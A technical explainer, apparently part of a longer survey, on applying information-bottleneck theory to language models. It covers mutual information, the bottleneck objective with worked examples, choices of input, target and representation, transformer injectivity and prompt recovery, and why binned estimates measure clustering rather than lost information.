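# Information-bottleneck analysis of language models: how it is done and what it can explain

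## The information bottleneck and its application to neural networks

The information bottleneck is a method from information theory for summarising one variable while keeping what it reveals about another. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) introduced it in *The information bottleneck method*, using speech as a running example. A transcript of a recording has orders of magnitude lower entropy than the sound wave and loses nothing for a reader who only wants the words, but it is nearly useless for identifying the speaker. The method therefore needs a second variable, the target, and treats information in the input as relevant if it helps to predict that target.

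A neural network also turns its input into internal summaries to make a prediction, and researchers have used the bottleneck to describe those summaries since 2015. With language models, they want to know what a model keeps from the preceding text, what it discards, and whether discarding information helps explain how well the model works.

### Entropy, mutual information and the data processing inequality

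Entropy measures uncertainty about a variable. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only about 0.47 bits, since its outcome is rarely a surprise. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after someone learns Y. Mutual information is the difference:

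I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ].

It is symmetric, never negative, and zero exactly when X and Y are independent. (Papers that use natural logarithms report it in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.)

Reversibly relabeling either variable does not change their mutual information, so researchers can use it to compare networks with quite different internals. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) acknowledge that this invariance is also a limitation. Randomly shuffling the inputs leaves every information value the same, so mutual information alone cannot distinguish a simple rule from a very complicated one.

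The data processing inequality concerns what happens when one variable passes through another. Suppose Z depends on Y only through X, as a summary of X does; the three then form a Markov chain, Y – X – Z. The inequality states that

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y) and I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Z).

Processing X cannot add information about Y, and a summary of X cannot contain more information about Y than it contains about X.

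### The 1999 problem

In rate-distortion theory, the older theory of lossy compression, the analyst has to supply a distortion function: a rule for how bad each error is. For speech or text nobody knows the right one. Tishby and colleagues replaced it with the target variable. Given the joint distribution of an input X and a target Y, they look for a representation Z, defined by the probabilities p(z|x) with which each input goes to each codeword, that minimises

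I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y).

The method is meant to reduce I(X;Z), the input information, while keeping I(Z;Y), the target information. The parameter β ≥ 0 weights the target term, so one bit about the target is worth β bits about the input. At β = 0 every input collapses into a single codeword, and as β grows the best representation becomes more and more detailed. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) gives the equivalent constrained form, which is perhaps easier to picture, where I(X;Z) is made as small as possible while I(Z;Y) stays above some threshold. Some authors attach β to the input term instead, so a large β in their papers means more compression.

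The information bottleneck generalises the minimal sufficient statistic, an older idea from statistics. A sufficient statistic is a function of the data that retains all the information the data contain about some unknown, and a minimal sufficient statistic is the simplest such function. Outside special families of distributions, a sufficient statistic usually has to grow with the sample size. The bottleneck relaxes the requirement of sufficiency by allowing the summary to be random and to lose some information about the target in return for a shorter description.

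Setting the derivative of the objective to zero yields three equations that any solution must satisfy together:

p(z|x) = p(z) exp( −β D( p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z) ) ) / N(x,β)

p(z) = Σₓ p(x) p(z|x)

p(y|z) = Σₓ p(y|x) p(x|z)

N makes the probabilities sum to one. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution approximates another. The top equation assigns an input mostly to codewords that are common and that give similar predictions of Y to the input itself. A larger β penalises differences in prediction more heavily. The other two equations recompute how often each codeword occurs and what it implies about Y. Tishby and colleagues stress that the divergence emerges from the optimisation as the distortion measure, rather than being assumed at the start.

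An iterative algorithm solves the equations. It starts from a guess for p(z|x), computes the other two distributions from it, puts them back into the top equation, and repeats until the distributions stop changing. Doing this for many values of β and plotting the resulting pairs of I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) traces the optimal curve if each run finds the true optimum. The procedure converges, but possibly not to that optimum, and Tishby and colleagues note that their proof does not imply a unique solution.

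### An example with four inputs

Let X take the values 1 to 4 with equal probability, and let Y be low when X is 1 or 2 and high when X is 3 or 4. X has 2 bits of entropy and Y has 1. The first of three possible codes copies X exactly, the second gives 1 and 2 one codeword and 3 and 4 another, and the third gives every input the same codeword. Lower values of the objective are better.

| Code | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | Objective at β = 2 | Objective at β = 0.5 |
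|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of X | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Each half merged | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Constant | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 | 0 |

At β = 2 the merged code is best. It keeps all the information about the half and drops the irrelevant distinctions between 1 and 2 and between 3 and 4. At β = 0.5 the constant is best, because each bit about the target offsets only half a bit of input information but requires keeping at least one.

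Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019) show in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* that a constant code is optimal for any dataset when β is 1 or less. The data processing inequality gives I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Z), so the objective cannot fall below zero, and the constant code already scores zero. The threshold is higher when the targets are noisy. Wu and colleagues trained networks on an approximate bottleneck objective to tell handwritten zeros from ones, after flipping 20% of the labels at random. Accuracy stayed at chance below β = 3.25 and rose sharply above it.

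The iteration can be followed by hand with two codewords, a and b, and a weak initial preference in which low inputs go to a with probability 0.6 and high inputs with probability 0.4. Because X determines Y, each round of the three equations raises the odds of the preferred codeword to the power β. At β = 2, the odds go from 1.5 to 2.25 to about 5 to about 26, so the probability rises from 60% to 69%, 84% and 96%, and the code converges to the merged code. At β = 0.5, each round takes the square root of the odds, so the probability falls from 60% to 55%, 53% and 51%, and the codewords end up carrying no information about the input.

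The result also depends on the starting guess. If the procedure starts at β = 0.5 with an exact copy of X in four codewords, one round spreads each input evenly over the two codewords of its half. This is equivalent to the merged code with each codeword duplicated, and the procedure stops there with a score of 0.5, although the constant code would achieve a better score of 0.

### The information plane

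Each code in the example is a point on the information plane, which plots input information on the horizontal axis and target information on the vertical axis. Tishby and colleagues already used this name in 1999. The optimal curve is the boundary of the pairs of values that a representation can achieve. It rises and then flattens, so each additional bit of input information adds less information about the target. Where the curve is smooth, its slope at the solution for a given β is 1/β.

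In the four-value example, the curve rises in a straight line from (0, 0) to the merged code at (1, 1), then stays flat to the copy at (2, 1). Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, prove that the curve has this shape whenever Y is a function of X. Every β above 1 selects the corner at (1, 1), and at β = 1 all points on the rising part tie. Varying β therefore cannot trace the curve, but squaring the input term in the objective fixes this.

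Their other objection seems to me harder to fix because it concerns the criterion itself. A code that outputs the half with probability 0.5 and a blank otherwise lies exactly on the optimal curve, at (0.5, 0.5), even though it captures no structure in the input.

When Kolchinsky and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, one of its nearly optimal solutions put the 1s in one cluster, the 7s in another and the other eight digits in a third. Other runs with the same settings grouped the digits differently. These caveats apply well beyond toy problems, because Y also counts as a function of X in any dataset where no input occurs twice, and long passages of text rarely repeat word for word.

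Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe one continuous case with an exact solution, in which X and Y are jointly Gaussian. The best representation is then a noisy linear projection of X. As β grows, the projection adds directions one at a time, starting with the one that Y predicts best. If knowing Y leaves a fraction λ of the variance in a direction unexplained, that direction enters at β = 1/(1 − λ), which is about 1.1 for λ = 0.1 and 10 for λ = 0.9. For complicated distributions, Goldfeld and Polyanskiy say the problem seems impossible to solve even numerically, especially when only samples are available. Text is surely such a case, so an analyst can try to estimate where a language model's representations lie on the plane but has no exact optimal curve to compare them with.

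### How a transformer turns tokens into hidden states

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains, the model then computes the probability of a whole sequence by multiplying the probability of the first token by that of the second given the first, that of the third given the first two, and so on. The model's only task during this kind of training is therefore to predict the next token.

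Most current language models are transformers, the architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced. A transformer first looks up a vector for each token, and a stack of layers then updates these vectors. The vector at one token position after one layer is called a hidden state. In the original model, each hidden state held 512 numbers.

Every layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention moves information between positions. Learned matrices produce a query, a key and a value from each hidden state, and the match between one position's query and another's key determines the attention weight, which is how much of the other's value the first position receives. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and in a model that writes text from left to right they are zero for all later positions, as *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest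 Neighbors* (2026) explains. Without that mask, the model could look up the token it is supposed to predict. The feed-forward network works on each position separately.

Neither part overwrites the hidden state. Each adds its output to what is already there, through what engineers call a residual connection. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the update for position i at layer l as

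hᵢˡ = hᵢˡ⁻¹ + aᵢˡ + fᵢˡ,

where a is the contribution of attention and f that of the feed-forward network. After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same sequence of steps, so the basic design has lasted.

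In the simplest bottleneck reading, X is the text so far, Y is the next token and Z is some set of hidden states. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the token that came next. Kolchinsky and colleagues show, for classifiers, that this loss is never smaller than H(Y|Z), and the same argument applies to next tokens. Since I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z), lowering the loss raises a lower bound on I(Z;Y). The standard loss does not penalise I(X;Z), so if a language model compresses its input, the compression must come from the architecture, the optimiser or the nature of the task.

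### The 2015 proposal for deep networks

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proposed to treat every layer of a network as a bottleneck representation. Their starting point was that each layer receives its input only from the layer before, so the layers form a Markov chain and the data processing inequality applies at every step. With Z₁, Z₂ and so on for successive layers,

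I(X;Y) ≥ I(Z₁;Y) ≥ I(Z₂;Y) ≥ …

and the input information falls, or at least cannot rise, in the same order. A trained network thus becomes a path on the information plane, running down and to the left from the raw input.

Tishby and Zaslavsky argued that a good network's path should lie close to the optimal curve, with deeper layers corresponding to smaller values of β. They conjectured that the best positions for layers come just after the critical values of β at which the optimal representation changes structure. The paper contains no experiments, and the path in its main figure is hypothetical. They did not expect ordinary training to reach the optimum, but they believed that the layers of a trained network move toward it, and they hoped that new algorithms would bring them closer.

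Alomrani (2021) points out in *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* that residual connections to deeper layers break the Markov chain, because information can travel around a layer. Kolchinsky and colleagues reply, in effect, that the inequalities still hold if the analyst picks groups of neurons that do form a chain. In a standard transformer, the hidden states at all positions of one layer are such a group, since the next layer reads nothing else. A single position's hidden state is not enough, because attention can bring in information from other positions, so its information about the full text can increase with depth.

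Kolchinsky and colleagues raise the other objection. If a classifier makes no errors on its training data, its last layer must contain all of H(Y), and so must every earlier layer, by the data processing inequality. The path is then horizontal, because deeper layers may discard information about the input but lose none about the target. The sloping path in the 2015 figure therefore cannot occur on that data.

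Two years later, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby hypothesized that training first fits the target, raising I(Z;Y), and then spends most of its steps compressing the input, lowering I(X;Z). Their evidence came from experiments with small networks, and other researchers soon disputed it.

That hypothesis only describes how two quantities change during training, and it could be true of every network even if compression did no good. The stronger claim is that compression causes good generalisation, meaning good performance on data from outside the training set. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby wrote that they believed compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning. Tishby and Zaslavsky had gone further in 2015, writing that "Compression is thus necessary for generalization."

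Their argument for necessity rests on a bound on how far the information estimated from a sample can differ from the true value. The bound grows with K, the number of codewords in the representation, and shrinks with √n, where n is the number of training examples. They took the effective K to be about 2 to the power I(X;Z), so each additional bit of input information doubles the possible error. But the bound limits only the worst case, so a representation with a loose bound may still generalise well.

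Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023) later proved, in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, that controlling the information bottleneck is one way to control generalisation error. They did not show that it is necessary, and Saxe et al. (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, had already reported networks that generalise without compressing, and others that compress without generalising.

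## Choosing the input, the target and the representation

Before asking whether a language model compresses its input, an analyst has to decide what X, Y and Z stand for. In an image classifier, X is the image, Y is its label and Z is a layer. A language model has several candidates for each, because it processes a sequence, predicts a token at every position, and has a separate hidden state for every position at every layer. Two analysts who choose differently can validly reach opposite conclusions about compression in the same model on the same text.

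### The input

Take the text "Dogs often sleep late" and the hidden state Z at "often". The narrowest choice of X is the current token, "often". Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) used this choice in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* to compare transformers trained for different tasks. They kept only the 1,000 most frequent tokens, so I(X;Z) could not exceed about 10 bits. With this X, a fall in I(X;Z) means that the state carries less information about the token at its own position, but implies nothing about the earlier words.

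A wider choice is an n-gram, a run of n consecutive tokens that ends at the current one. In a study of pretraining, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, used widths from one to four. At width two, X is "Dogs often". Z is still the single state at "often", and the wider label only sorts such states into finer groups. The chain rule for mutual information gives

I(Z; previous, current) = I(Z; current) + I(Z; previous | current),

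so exact input information cannot fall as the label widens, and the last term isolates what the state carries about the earlier word. The cost is in data. Most four-token sequences are rare, and a group with one member looks perfectly uniform whatever the model does. Conklin and colleagues found that estimates for one to three tokens began to settle by 5,000 text samples, but they treat the four-token estimates as less robust.

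Using the whole prompt as the input X is closest to the 1999 definition, because the state of an ordinary transformer depends on nothing else. But long prompts rarely repeat, and in a sample of n distinct, equally weighted prompts, X has log₂ n bits of entropy. Any representation that differs for each prompt, however slightly, carries all of those bits.

### The target

The obvious choice for the target Y is the next token. *The Generalization Ridge* (Chang, Deng and Chen, 2025) represents it by its embedding, the vector the model looks up for that token. This leaves the exact mutual information unchanged as long as no two tokens share a vector, but it can change an estimate that depends on distances between vectors.

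Predicting the next token is only part of what a hidden state is for. Voita and colleagues point out that the state at one position also supplies information used to build the states of later tokens. If a model keeps "Dogs" available for a "they" ten words later, that information will probably count as irrelevant when the target is the next token.

Conklin and colleagues define Y as the text that follows, because the training loss at later positions also adjusts the earlier state through attention. In practice they give the input and Y the same width, so "Dogs often" is paired with "sleep late". In one experiment, Chang and colleagues used the whole reference summary of a news article as Y.

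A task label is a much smaller target. A positive-or-negative sentiment label has at most 1 bit of entropy, so nearly everything in a long review becomes irrelevant by definition. That may suit a model trained to classify reviews. But a general language model also has to continue the text, and its states can contain much of the information needed for that while containing little about the label.

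For reasoning models, researchers often choose the correct answer as the target Y. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, take Y to be the last-layer state the model produces when given only that answer. Y therefore depends on the model and on how the answer is written, so "0.5" and "1/2" give different vectors even though they are the same answer.

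Using the correct target as Y is also different from using the model's own prediction. The model computes its prediction from its hidden states, so if Z is a full layer, the chain is X – Z – prediction. For the true target, the chain is Y – X – Z. Kowsher, Prottasha and colleagues (2025), in *How Bidirectionality Helps Language Models Learn Better via Dynamic Bottleneck Estimation*, use task labels as Y but state a theorem about their estimator for the chain X – Z – Y. For true labels, that chain would mean that Z kept all the information X has about Y, which is one of the things the analysis is meant to test.

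### The representation

The simplest choice for Z is the hidden state at one position. Chang and colleagues use the last position, from which the model predicts the next token. They also measure the change in that state between consecutive layers, to see what each layer adds.

Another option is to pool the states at all positions into one vector. *Pool Me Wisely* (2025) lists the usual rules: the mean, the sum, the largest value in each coordinate, or the state of one designated token. Because the pooled vector is a function of the layer's states, the exact information it carries cannot exceed what they carry together. *Monkey Jump* (2026) argues that the last position's state carries at least as much information about the input as the mean does, if states preserve information about their prefixes and attention gathers it.

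Yang, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Information Processing in Large Language Models*, compromise their measurement by using the correct label to pool the token states. They derive a direction in the space of hidden states for each emotion label. For each text, they then project every token's state onto the direction of the correct label and add up the results. The sum always lies along that direction, so the label can be identified from it at any layer by anyone who knows the directions, unless the sum is zero or two labels' directions lie on the same line. The exact information about the label is therefore already at its maximum in the early layers, and the rise that Yang and colleagues measure in later layers cannot be an increase in it.

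The definition of Z can also guarantee a theoretical result. Kowsher and colleagues prove that bidirectional models, which use context on both sides of a token, retain at least as much information as left-to-right models. But they define the bidirectional representation as the left-to-right states plus a second set of states. Adding a variable never lowers mutual information, so the proof would work for any second set. A trained bidirectional model such as BERT does not contain a left-to-right model's states as a separate part, so the theorem does not directly apply to it.

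"All positions at a layer" can mean several things. The data processing inequality applies to the joint variable, which concatenates every state at the layer, but this variable has so many dimensions that it is very hard to estimate. Conklin and colleagues instead treat the states at different positions as separate draws of one variable.

Others use no X or Y. They take the matrix of states from a single prompt and measure how evenly its variation spreads over different directions. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that this measure must be low whenever the first token's state is far larger than the rest, so leaving out that token could change the result. *Layer by Layer* (2025) distinguishes this measure, the within-prompt entropy, from the entropy of whole-prompt vectors across a dataset. Within-prompt entropy is low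 when the tokens of one text have similar states, while the dataset entropy is low when different texts have similar vectors.

Finally, an analyst can compute an entropy for each layer and average the values, as Conklin and colleagues do. This gives one number per model, which makes many models easy to compare. But a fall in some layers can cancel a rise in others, and the average cannot support any claim about depth.

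### What the data processing inequality permits

The exact information in a full layer cannot rise with depth, so it cannot fall and then recover, as Voita and colleagues note. They did observe this pattern at single positions in a model trained to fill in masked words, and concluded that the extra information came from other tokens in the context.

Before the first layer, the state at "often" reflects only that token and its place in the sequence. After one round of attention, it may also reflect "Dogs". In a left-to-right model, the state cannot carry more information than the entropy of the text up to its position. In *InfoFlow*, Yu, Bao and colleagues (2026) track this process by giving each position a set that initially contains only itself. If an attention head mainly retrieves one other position, the receiving position adds that position's set to its own. With one head per layer, the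 set can at most double in size at each layer, so it covers up to 2, 4 and 8 positions after one, two and three layers.

This kind of gain is relocation, since the layer as a whole already held "Dogs" one position to the left. Exact relocation to the last position may be complete very early. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) compared the last position's states for 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no pair closer than 0.000001, their threshold for a collision, at any layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last.

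If the first-layer state already identifies the prompt, it contains all the information the prompt provides about any target, and later layers cannot add more. A rise in measured information between layers 5 and 20, for example, must then come from the information becoming easier to decode or from estimation error. The first explanation is plausible, because Yu and colleagues show that the network size their construction needs to recover tokens from a fixed-width state grows exponentially with the number of tokens packed into it. So a state can differ between two prompts even though no decoder of reasonable size can use the difference.

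When a model generates text, information can also travel from deep layers back to shallow ones, because each token the model produces becomes part of its next input. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) puts this route's capacity at about 17 bits per token for a vocabulary of 100,000. The argument from layer to layer still holds for a fixed text, but it does not rule out a rise in information from one generation step to the next.

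### One sentence with opposite verdicts

Suppose a tiny language contains four nouns (dog, dogs, cat, cats) and two adverbs (often, always). All eight noun-adverb pairs are equally likely, so the pair has 3 bits of entropy. The next word is "sleeps" if the noun is singular and "sleep" if it is plural.

In sentences such as "Dogs often sleep", the state at the adverb ("often") records only the adverb at an early layer. By a later layer, attention has copied in the noun ("dogs"), and the state no longer records the adverb.

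| Choice of X | I(X;Z), early layer | I(X;Z), later layer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current token | 1 bit | 0 bits | Compression |
| Both tokens | 1 bit | 2 bits | Expansion |

Target information rises from 0 to 1 bit in both cases. If Z is instead the full layer, with the noun's own state unchanged, input information about both tokens falls from 3 bits to 2, which again counts as compression. Target information stays at 1 bit throughout, which is consistent with the inequality.

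The data processing inequality guarantees I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Z) only if Z depends on Y solely through X. In the first row, Z at the later layer carries 1 bit about Y and nothing about X. This is possible because Z also depends on the noun, which X leaves out. Conklin and colleagues use the line I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) as their bound on optimal compression even when X is a single token, but the inequality does not guarantee that bound when X covers less than the context that Z reflects.

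Published measurements also differ in their choice of input X. Voita and colleagues found that information about the current token falls with depth in a left-to-right model. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the entropy of the state at a fixed position rises with depth in Llama 3.2-1B. These results are compatible because the second study in effect takes the whole prefix as X, since the entropy of a discrete state equals its information about the text so far when that text fully determines the state.

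### Choices in six published studies

| Study | Input X | Target Y | Representation Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voita and colleagues | Current token | Next token | One position's state at each layer |
| Conklin and colleagues | One to four tokens, ending at the current one | Following text of the same width | States at all positions as separate draws, with values averaged over layers |
| Chang and colleagues | Not measured | Embedding of the next token, or a full reference text | Last position's state at each layer, and its change between layers |
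| Yang and colleagues | The projected sum at layer 0 | Direction of the correct emotion label | Token states projected onto that direction and summed |
| Kowsher and colleagues | Input sequence | Task label | Layer output, with several pooled and single-token readouts |
| Qian and colleagues | Not measured | Last-layer state of the correct answer | Last-layer state at each generated token |

### What a report has to state

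To interpret an information value from a language model, a reader needs to know:

- What X is, how much entropy it has in the sample, and which cases the analyst filtered out.
- Whether Y is the true target or the model's own output, how the analyst encoded it, and its entropy. A value of 0.9 bits is nearly everything for a two-way label and rather little for a next token.
- Which layers and positions went into Z, including whether the first token did, and how the analyst pooled or rescaled the states. Chang and colleagues and Conklin and colleagues both rescale states to unit length, which discards whatever the length carried.
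- Whether the analyst used Y to construct Z, and which Markov chain any stated bound relies on.
- Where the text came from, how many passages there were and how long, and how often the same value of X recurs.
- The estimator, its settings and its unit. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which the choice of estimator had a profound effect on the results. Conklin and colleagues rescale their entropies to lie between 0 and 1, while Qian and colleagues use a kernel-based dependence score that is not in bits at all, so their numbers cannot be compared directly.

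## Deciding what counts as compression when the network loses nothing

For most networks, theory gives the exact value of I(X;Z) once X, Y and Z are fixed, and that value is the same at every layer. The natural test for compression, which is to compute I(X;Z) at each layer and look for a fall, therefore doesn't work for these networks, so any claim that a language model compresses its input depends on some other measure.

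### Why the exact value is infinite or constant

A network that adds no random noise is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same representation. H(Z|X) is then zero, and I(X;Z) equals the entropy of Z.

With a continuous input, that entropy is usually infinite. Suppose X is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a layer computes Z = X/1000. Anyone who knows Z exactly can multiply it by 1,000 and read off as many binary digits of X as they like, each worth one bit. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) proves that I(X;Z) is infinite for almost every choice of weights, even in layers narrower than the input. The proof assumes that the input has a continuous density on some region. It also assumes that the activation function, which each neuron applies to its weighted sum, is either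 smooth and strictly increasing, like tanh, or stretches and shrinks distances only within fixed limits, like leaky ReLU.

Text is discrete, so the discrete case matters more for language models. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) considers a finite set of inputs and strictly increasing activation functions. For all weights outside a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a continuous distribution hits with probability zero, the network is injective, meaning that different inputs get different representations. I(X;Z) then equals H(X). One of the paper's networks had 4,096 equally likely inputs, so its exact input information was 12 bits at every layer and every step of training. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy add that the target information is also constant, at I(X;Y), so all the layers are at a single point on the information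 plane.

Ordinary ReLU outputs zero for every negative number, so it can merge inputs. But Amjad and Geiger show that, for discrete inputs, the exact mutual information between the input and the layer's output changes only in jumps, when two inputs merge or separate. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so gradient-based training cannot minimise it.

This also undermines the 2015 argument that compression limits generalisation error. If each of n training examples keeps its own representation, the effective number of codewords K equals n, so the bound grows with more data, roughly as n/√n = √n. Alomrani also objects that networks designed to be invertible matched the best results of their time on standard benchmarks, even though they cannot compress in the exact sense.

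### Transformers almost surely keep the whole prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that a transformer is almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts always produce different hidden states at the last position. This is not obvious, because layer normalisation discards each hidden state's original size, residual additions can cancel, and attention mixes many positions into one. The theorem covers decoder-only (left-to-right) transformers with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. It requires that the initial weights come from a continuous distribution and that training consists of finitely many gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

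The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their last-position states as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, so one choice of weights that separates the two prompts is enough to show that the weights giving them the same state have measure zero. If the prompts differ in their last token, the network can separate them by passing that token's embedding straight through. If they differ only earlier, one attention head can copy the first differing token to the last position. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weights that make at least one pair collide still have measure zero, and random initialisation avoids them with probability one.

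Training cannot flatten a region of weights that has volume into that set, which has measure zero. Each gradient step is an analytic function of the weights, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the step changes volume locally, is nonzero almost everywhere. The step can therefore stretch or bend a region but cannot reduce its volume to zero. The same argument works for training on small batches.

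The theorem applies only to networks with smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU but includes all 18 models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed. Collisions are also possible by design, because swapping two tokens with exactly the same embedding changes nothing. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the theory to each layer separately and lists common training practices that the theory does not cover, including gradient clipping and low-precision updates. Computers also store weights on a finite grid, where arguments about measure zero do not strictly apply. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect injectivity in real models, but tests have to provide the evidence.

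Nikolaou and colleagues searched 100,000 prompts on each of six models and found no collisions. In a harder test, they took the ten prompts with the closest states and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. For Gemma3-1B, a small open model, this gave about 343 billion pairs, and again they found no collisions.

In another test, they put 10,000 different Wikipedia passages before the same unfinished sentence, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", so that the next token was always "dog". If Y is that token, an ideal bottleneck would give all 10,000 prompts the same representation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 0.046 apart after the first layer and 6.227 apart after the last. The model kept information about the passages even though they made no difference to its top prediction.

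### Recovering the prompt

If hidden states identify prompts, it should be possible to recover a prompt from its states. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SIPIT, which needs the model's weights and the hidden states at every position of one layer. SIPIT recovers the text from left to right, so the preceding tokens are already known at each position. It runs the model on candidates for the next token and keeps the one that reproduces the observed state, using gradients to choose which candidates to try first. The number of trials is at most the prompt's length in tokens times the vocabulary size.

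SIPIT recovered every token of 100 20-token prompts in GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took about 3,890 seconds. The method tolerates errors in the observed states if they are smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates. These results rely on the states from a whole layer, so only one new token has to be recovered from each state. Recovering a long prompt from the last state alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for future work.

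Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search on the last layer of GPT-2 Small. They adjusted a continuous vector until it reproduced the observed state, then looked for a nearby token. This recovered 66.9% of 450 ten-token prompts exactly. With twice as many steps and five times as many candidate tokens, it recovered 97.5% of 200 prompts.

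Most of the errors involved very common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, whose embeddings lie close to many others. The wrong tokens did not reproduce the observed states, so the search had missed information that the states still contained. The accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for successful ones.

### Rounding can create collisions

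Quantisation means storing numbers with fewer bits, and its effect depends on which numbers are rounded. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of several models to 4 bits and found no collisions. Von Strauss instead rounded the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after the model had computed them. Rounding to 8 bits caused no collisions, but rounding to 4 bits, which allows only 16 levels per coordinate, made 1,713 pairs of prompts collide, mostly in the deeper layers.

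Von Strauss also derives a safe step size for such rounding. With a step of δ, each coordinate moves by at most δ/2, so a state with d coordinates moves by at most √d·δ/2. Two states cannot round to the same point if each moves by less than half the distance between them. Rounding is therefore safe when δ is below m/√d, where m is the smallest distance between any two states. This model's states have 4,096 coordinates, so the limit is m/64. Coarser steps may also be harmless, since this limit covers the worst case.

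These collisions remove very little information. In a sample of 100,000 equally likely prompts, 1,713 separate colliding pairs would remove about 0.034 of the 16.6 bits needed to identify a prompt.

### What binning measures

If the exact information is constant, the falling curves in published studies of deterministic networks must come from how the information was measured. Many of those studies divided each neuron's activation range into bins and computed the mutual information between the input and the binned activations.

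Suppose four equally likely inputs give a neuron the activations 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. Bins of width 0.5 put the first two inputs in one bin and the last two in another, which gives 1 bit. Bins of width 0.1 separate all four and give the correct 2 bits. If we multiply the activations by 0.1 and the next layer's weights by 10, the network's output stays the same, but all four activations fall into the first 0.5-wide bin, which gives 0 bits.

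| Activations | Exact | Bin width 0.5 | Bin width 0.1 | Bin width 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 0.01, 0.02, 0.08, 0.09 | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

A study using the coarse bins would report that the second network had compressed its input completely. If the network's next layer multiplies by 10, the coarse estimate then rises from 0 bits back to 1. The data processing inequality rules out such a rise for exact information, but Goldfeld and Polyanskiy warn that the inequality does not hold for binned values. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites a related finding that binned information can act like weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights.

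Fitting the bins to the observed range removes the dependence on scale but makes the result sensitive to outliers. With two bins, a fifth input with an activation of 10 would widen each bin to about 5, and the original four would all fall into one bin. Language models have such outliers, since the first token's state can be far larger than the rest.

In high dimensions, binning has the opposite problem. Goldfeld and colleagues used only two bins per neuron on a network that had processed 10,000 images of digits. The estimate stayed near its maximum of 13.3 bits in every layer throughout training, although individual neurons showed a decline. With two bins per coordinate, a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible cells, so different prompts will rarely share one.

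Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that binned information measures clustering, because it falls when representations gather in fewer bins. This fall may well be worth knowing about, but it does not mean the network has lost Shannon information.

### Measures that can change

To define a quantity that can decrease, an analyst has to specify either when two states count as the same or who has to tell them apart. The main options give "compression" different meanings, and the rescaling in the example affects the resulting measures differently.

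| Measure | What "compression" means | What to specify | Effect of the rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact information | Different inputs get identical states | Nothing further | None |
| Fixed resolution | More inputs share a cell | Cell size | Can fall to zero |
| Noise inside the network | Noise makes more inputs indistinguishable | Noise level | Falls, and the output gets noisier |
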